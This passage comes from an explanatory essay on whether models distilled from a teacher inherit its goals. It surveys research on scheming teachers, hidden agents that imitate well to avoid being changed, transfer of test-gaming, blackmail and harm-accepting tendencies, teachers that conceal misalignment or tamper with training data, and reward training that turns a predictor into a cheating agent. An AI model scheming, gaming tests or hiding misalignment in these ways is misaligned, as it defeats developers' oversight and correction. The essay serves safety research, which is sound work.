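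This counts against the idea that a student absorbs everything in its teacher. If a teacher had a goal that never affected its outputs during distillation, a randomly initialized student would have no way to learn it. But the reassurance is limited. The distillation data included Korean text, so the student could copy the teacher's poor Korean instead of having to guess. Korean also takes a great deal of training to learn, while a capable model may need only a little training to become more willing to delete files or accept a risk to people. And developers of language models rarely start a student from random weights. They usually start from a trained model, which already has whatever dispositions its earlier training produced.

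### From installed traits to learned goals

Nearly all of these teachers got their traits from a system prompt, fine-tuning on chosen examples or a steering vector. None acquired a goal the way a maze agent does, by trying actions and earning reward for reaching an outcome. The chess teacher comes closest, but optimizing for reward changed only a single vector of 5,120 numbers, not the model's weights.

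The argument about the first training step doesn't depend on what changed the teacher, so it should also apply to changes made by reinforcement learning. Conditions for this transfer are quite favorable when a laboratory merges specialists that, like some of those in *Branch and Consolidate*, started from the same model as the student and stayed close to it. A coding specialist that had learned to game its tests might then pass on some of that inclination through its honest solutions, even if the developers had deleted every transcript in which it cheated. It is hard to judge how likely this is in practice. The agent, ManagerBench and chess experiments all trained small adapters, and Blank and colleagues' failure with full fine-tuning suggests that a laboratory that updates all the weights could see less of the effect. Dubiński and colleagues also point out that real distillation datasets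 are much larger and more varied than theirs, and they did not test what difference that would make.

The case is weaker for the game-playing students. Many of the Atari students were smaller than their teachers, so they can't have started from the same weights, and Lyle and colleagues started their Procgen students from random weights. Anything those students learned from their teachers had to be learnable from the teachers' action probabilities by a network with different starting weights.

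The traits also differ from the pursuit of a goal. Most of the tests measured a single choice, such as which animal to name, which tool to use first, or which of two options to take. An agent can strongly prefer one option and still give up at the first obstacle. None of the experiments moved a goal, but Tang and Yen blocked the route to one in a test where the safe way to finish a task kept failing and a harmful tool was available. When the tool's name made the harm explicit, students of the harm-accepting teacher used it more often than students of the harm-avoiding one, though the wider results depended on the tool's name and on the scoring. Because the test offered students the alternative, it shows more about what they were willing to do than about whether they could find a new route themselves. The chess games, in which students had up to 100 steps to get around the rules, gave them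 more opportunity to find one.

The comparison of a coin-seeking and a running CoinRun teacher could help here if researchers ran it twice, with both teachers starting from the same random weights. The students would start from those weights in one version and from new random weights in the other. If the coin-seeker's student turned back for a moved coin only in the first version, the goal would have passed through quirks that the two networks shared. If it turned back in both, the teacher's play on ordinary levels would have been enough to pass on the goal.

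## The arguments over whether a copy of a goal-seeking agent seeks goals

AI safety researchers were arguing about imitation and goals before most of these experiments were run. They usually asked whether a very capable imitator of humans would be dangerous. Some of their arguments change, and a few reverse, when the teacher is instead a network trained to maximize reward.

### What the teacher would never do

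Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few humans who had it would accept extinction. An imitator that did these things would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

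An earlier theorem, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), makes part of this precise. It covers a learner that can query its teacher for help in an environment that never restarts. The learner deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to query the teacher. If an event would have been unlikely with the teacher in control throughout, the theorem bounds its probability with the learner in control. The queries also quickly become rare.

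The corridor example shows why asking helps. Suppose the learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible rule gives it, and asks with the remaining probability. In an ordinary corridor, "go to the goal" and "go right" both give 0.99 to the right-hand step and 0.01 to the left-hand one. These add up to 1, so the learner never asks. When the goal first appears on the left, the rules disagree, and the lowest probability for each direction is 0.01. The learner then asks with probability 0.98, and one typical answer favors the correct rule by 99 to 1.

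The informal argument has a serious problem because an ordinary clone can't ask its teacher what to do. Even if the clone matches its teacher well in the recorded situations, it may act differently in others, and no recording shows what a person does with the chance to take over the world. Cohen and Hutter therefore have to assume that the imitator extrapolates sensibly. This assumption is fairly plausible for imitators of people, since human behavior and writing contain much evidence about what people would refuse to do.

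A teacher trained on reward weakens the argument much more. The theorem holds for any teacher, but it limits only events that the teacher would make unlikely. If a CoinRun teacher runs past moved coins, a more accurate copy is more likely to run past them too. Cohen and Hutter regard reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term as dangerous, because training makes them as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They don't discuss students of such agents, but by their reasoning a faithful copy of a dangerous agent would also be dangerous. We also know much less about what such an agent would never do than about what a person would never do.

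### A copy that plans further than its teacher

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) assumes that human decisions come partly from planning and argues that a flexible network trained to imitate them, if it favors simple explanations, should learn something close to the planning process. It probably won't learn the process exactly, so it may plan toward a somewhat different end and pick up dangerous intermediate goals. In Krueger's example, the human plans only a limited time ahead and the network learns to plan without that limit. Krueger adds that the teacher need not be human. The argument applies to any teacher whose decisions look like long-range planning, including many reinforcement-learning experts.

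In a game version, the teacher might go for rewards up to 20 steps away and ignore the rest. If every recorded reward was within 20 steps, the simpler rule "go for rewards" fits the data as well as the teacher's actual rule. The student might then be more persistent than its teacher, crossing the whole map for a reward the teacher would have ignored.

In the comments on Krueger's post, one reader suggested that a second network, a discriminator, could try to tell the imitator from the human. If the human accepts correction and the imitator resists it, their actions will differ, and a discriminator at least as capable as the imitator should detect the difference. Krueger didn't expect anyone to have such a discriminator in time. The post itself lists other reasons for doubt: the mistakes might be harmless, developers might choose networks that can't plan, and the human might act on information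 that the imitator lacks, which is the imitation gap again.

Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to explain all of its data, and that an explanation in which people act like people in most contexts and like perfect planners in a few would be cumbersome. Even very careful human work, such as agonizing over the wording of a paper for hours, is easy to distinguish from the work of an optimizer that first takes over the world to make sure it succeeds. They accept that their point about explaining all the data wouldn't apply if every action in the dataset were optimal. But they don't see how anyone could build such a dataset, because people generally can't recognize optimal actions.

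The exception that Cohen and Hutter set aside fairly describes many policy distillation datasets. A well-trained expert in a small maze takes the shortest route nearly every time, and a simple calculation can confirm that the route is the shortest. Cohen and Hutter's remark about taking over the world still has some force, because an expert's optimal behavior within one episode of a maze game is not evidence that it plans beyond that episode.

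In experiments so far, the copies have mostly erred in the opposite direction from the one Krueger worries about. The chess student trained on Stockfish's estimates was slow to finish games it had effectively won. Leela's network played safe where its search would have sacrificed a piece, and ordinary clones didn't plan at all in new mazes. Planning might be easier for larger networks to learn, but experiments on copied game-players currently give Krueger's argument little support.

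### Why a prediction becomes an action

Cohen and Hutter also answer the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan, and concludes that gaining control over people would be useful to the planning part. They reply that a planning routine only outputs a plan. A routine might work out which emails would get some computers manufactured, but no one builds the computers until something sends the emails. In an imitator of humans, the routine exists only to help predict what a person would do.

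A copied agent does send the emails, because the student predicts its teacher's next action and then takes it. If it predicts by working out a route to the exit, it also walks that route. Cohen and Hutter's reply may still give good reason to doubt that the planning routine has goals of its own, but the student can carry out the teacher's plan either way.

A related worry, from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that the student could contain a hidden agent with an unrelated goal. This agent would imitate well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal afterward. Cohen and Hutter object that during training the agent would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should replace the agent with something simpler. They are less confident in this objection than in others because it depends on the network's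 design.

The objection that a hidden goal is unlikely works because such a goal does nothing to improve the student's predictions, but the teacher's own goal can improve them. If the recordings show the teacher turning around whenever the exit is behind it, a student that represents the exit and heads for it will predict the turns better than one that doesn't. Training should then strengthen the part of the network that does this. The same reasoning therefore makes an inherited goal more likely, as long as the data include situations in which the goal matters.

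### One agent or a guess about many

Ryan Greenblatt sets out the two main possibilities in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The essay is about a developer whose most capable model may be scheming, meaning that it secretly works against the developer. The developer could remove the bad transcripts from the strong model's output and train a weaker, trusted model on the rest. The trusted model might be the base model from which reinforcement learning produced the strong one.

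The case for inheritance is that transcripts carry a lot of information about the model that wrote them. Training a copy on enough of them might produce the same internal structure, with the same goal. For this to happen, it must be possible to infer the goal from transcripts that contain no bad actions. Greenblatt considers this quite plausible, and subliminal learning makes it more likely.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behavior wouldn't reveal its goal by itself. An agent that always goes right might want to reach the right end and plan well, or want to reach the left end and plan as badly as possible. These two agents act identically in every situation, so a student can predict both without settling which one it is copying. The difference would matter if later training improved the student's planning. Preferring simple explanations doesn't reliably identify the true combination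 of goal and planning ability either.

The student might instead become a predictor. In unfamiliar situations it would act like a sample from many different agents that all fit the training data. Greenblatt thinks this could be much safer than a single schemer, even if every one of those agents were a schemer, because they wouldn't all follow the same strategy and some would choose strategies bad enough for developers to notice. A schemer that the network only predicts also couldn't directly control the network's activations, and it might not control how the network generalizes from further training.

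Greenblatt also gives the main reasons for doubting this. The teacher's outputs may be so distinctive that only one kind of agent fits them, in which case the student would predict exactly what the teacher would do, including any rare betrayal. Or training might favor schemers whenever it produces a capable model that appears to behave well, and the student would then become a schemer because of how networks learn, whatever its teacher was like.

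### Telling a predictor from an agent

Researchers could look for the difference by putting the student in the same new situation many times. Suppose the goal is at the left end of the corridor for the first time, and the student starts ten steps from either end. A student with a single goal will go to the same end nearly every time. A predictor might instead assign probability 0.7 to having copied a "go to the goal" agent and 0.3 to having copied a "go right" agent. If each of those agents steps toward its preferred end with probability 0.99, the predictor's first step is to the left with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.696.

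If the predictor remembers its own steps, it uses them as evidence about which agent it is copying, like the deluded clones in the discussion of privileged teachers. After one step left, the probability it assigns to "go to the goal" rises to 0.996, so it keeps going left. In any one episode it looks like a determined agent, but it ends up on the left in about 70% of episodes and on the right in the rest.

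A predictor without memory steps left with probability 0.696 every time. It drifts toward the goal and gets there first in 99.97% of episodes, but takes about 25 steps on average instead of about 10. A researcher who recorded only where it ended up would conclude that it had a single goal. Researchers therefore need to record the whole path or, better, the probability of each action.

Always taking the student's most likely action would also hide the mixture, because a 51% preference would produce the same action as a 99% one. Differences between students trained from different random initial weights don't show that any one of them is a mixture, since each might have learned a single, different goal.

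Greenblatt suggests another test, which is to train the student further to imitate people or a weaker, harmless model. A predictor that acted like a schemer only because its data came from one should stop when the data change. A coherent schemer might behave well in the new training situations but still scheme in others.

### Evidence from two recent comparisons

Nobody appears to have run the corridor test on a distilled model, but *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) compared otherwise identical students whose teachers had different preferences. One teacher was the language model Qwen3.5-9B. The other was a version of it trained by reinforcement learning to favor gambles, which sometimes made up justifications for its choices. Each teacher wrote reasoning and answers for three datasets. The first had dilemmas in which the model could freely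 choose a gamble or a guaranteed outcome, the second had dilemmas with a rule that required the guaranteed outcome, and the third mixed some of those with everyday tasks.

Students of the gambling teacher learned to rationalize breaking the rule. This could happen even when their training dilemmas allowed either choice and so contained no violations. The effect also appeared in a Gemma model and a Llama-based one. This is a kind of conflict test, and the preference for gambles overrode the rule, which is good evidence that a student can carry a preference learned from reward into a new situation. But the preference was visible in the data, and a shift in the average rate of rule-breaking could come from a single settled preference or from a mixture.

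Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini models have after fine-tuning on example answers, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. They traced both largely to the model that had written the answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another model's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. The Nemotron student that learned to blackmail from Gemma followed a similar pattern.

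A student that infers what kind of model wrote its data would behave this way. Deleting a few hundred answers leaves plenty of other evidence about that model, whereas answers from a better-behaved model are evidence against the inference. The same results would be expected if the student had become a single agent like its teacher, so the results support inheritance without showing what form it takes. A third trait, expressions of negative emotion, depended less on the teacher.

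### Useful either way

Developers may be able to benefit from distillation without knowing whether the student inherits its teacher's goals. *The distillation double bind* (Westover et al., 2026) argues that either outcome helps a developer who suspects its model is misaligned. If the student inherits the misalignment, evidence of it may be easier to find in the student than in the teacher, because the student may not have inherited the teacher's skill at hiding it. If the student doesn't inherit the misalignment, the developer may have a harmless replacement that is nearly as capable.

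The argument works best if the outcomes are clear-cut, but a student might inherit some of the misalignment along with enough skill to hide it. A harmless replacement also requires capabilities to transfer faster than bad tendencies, and a scheming teacher might tamper with the data to prevent that. *Model Incrimination* (2026) points out that a concerning action can come from something as innocent as confusion, so a student's bad behavior doesn't prove much by itself.

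One reader asked whether an aligned teacher could accidentally produce a misaligned student, and was told that this seemed unlikely. How much a student's failed audit reveals about its teacher depends on how unlikely this is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the teacher is misaligned, and that a misaligned teacher's student would fail the audit 60% of the time. If students of aligned teachers fail 5% of the time, a failed audit raises the probability that the teacher is misaligned to 57%. If they fail only 0.5% of the time, it rises to 93%. In Dang and colleagues' plan-only test, even the student of a harmless teacher became much more destructive, so developers would need to run the same audit on students of teachers they trust.

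### Borrowed goals

Some researchers doubt that taking on another agent's goal makes an agent goal-directed at all. For example, an assistant that helps a person with one project, then switches as soon as the person takes up another, seems to be directed at whatever the person wants rather than at either project. It might also lack drives that usually come with having a goal, such as protecting itself or gathering resources of its own.

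If a frozen corridor clone passes all five behavioral tests and someone then retrains its teacher to go to a lamp instead, the clone still goes to the old goal. It no longer has any connection to the teacher, so it isn't tracking the teacher's goal. The doubt applies to a system that is still learning from its teacher, not to a finished copy.

It also cannot matter much that the clone's goal came from elsewhere. The teacher got its goal from a reward that an engineer designed, so if an outside origin disqualified the clone from having goals, it would disqualify the teacher too.

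The five tests can't distinguish a clone that pursues the goal from one that does what its teacher would do, as long as the teacher passes them too. Researchers would need mazes that the teacher fails, perhaps because they are too large for it. A clone that got lost at the same junctions as its teacher would be imitating it, while one that reached the goal would be pursuing the goal itself. The Procgen copies that outscored their teachers on new levels are slight evidence that copies can pursue the goal, although a copy can also do better just by leaving out some of its teacher's errors.

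The training process, however, does optimize for resemblance. A larger clone of the corridor teacher will reproduce the 1% of wrong steps more exactly, whereas more reward training would tend to remove them.

### Is agency the default?

These positions have different consequences for a common claim in AI safety, that training a capable system will produce a goal-directed agent unless developers prevent it.

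| Position | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter: a good imitator stays close to its teacher | It depends on the teacher. Imitators of people would be about as goal-directed as people, and copies of reward-trained agents about as goal-directed as those agents. |
| Krueger: imitating a planner produces a planner | It holds without any reward training, as long as planners produced the data. |
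| Training finds the teacher's internal structure | One expensive round of reinforcement learning can produce many cheap goal-directed copies. |
| The student becomes a predictor of many agents | It fails for pure imitation, at least in situations the data don't settle. |
| Training favors goal-directed networks whatever the teacher | It holds in its strongest form, and changing the teacher wouldn't help. |

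The predictor is the most reassuring of these possibilities, but developers often train a distilled model further on reward. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty doesn't reliably control the trained agent when the starting model is a predictor of the kind they analyze.

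Suppose the predictor models a mixture of agents and assigns a 1% probability to having copied one that cheats. A model that always acts as that agent has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, over a whole episode of any length. If cheating increases reward by more than the penalty for this divergence, further training can turn the predictor, which has no single goal, into an agent with a bad one.
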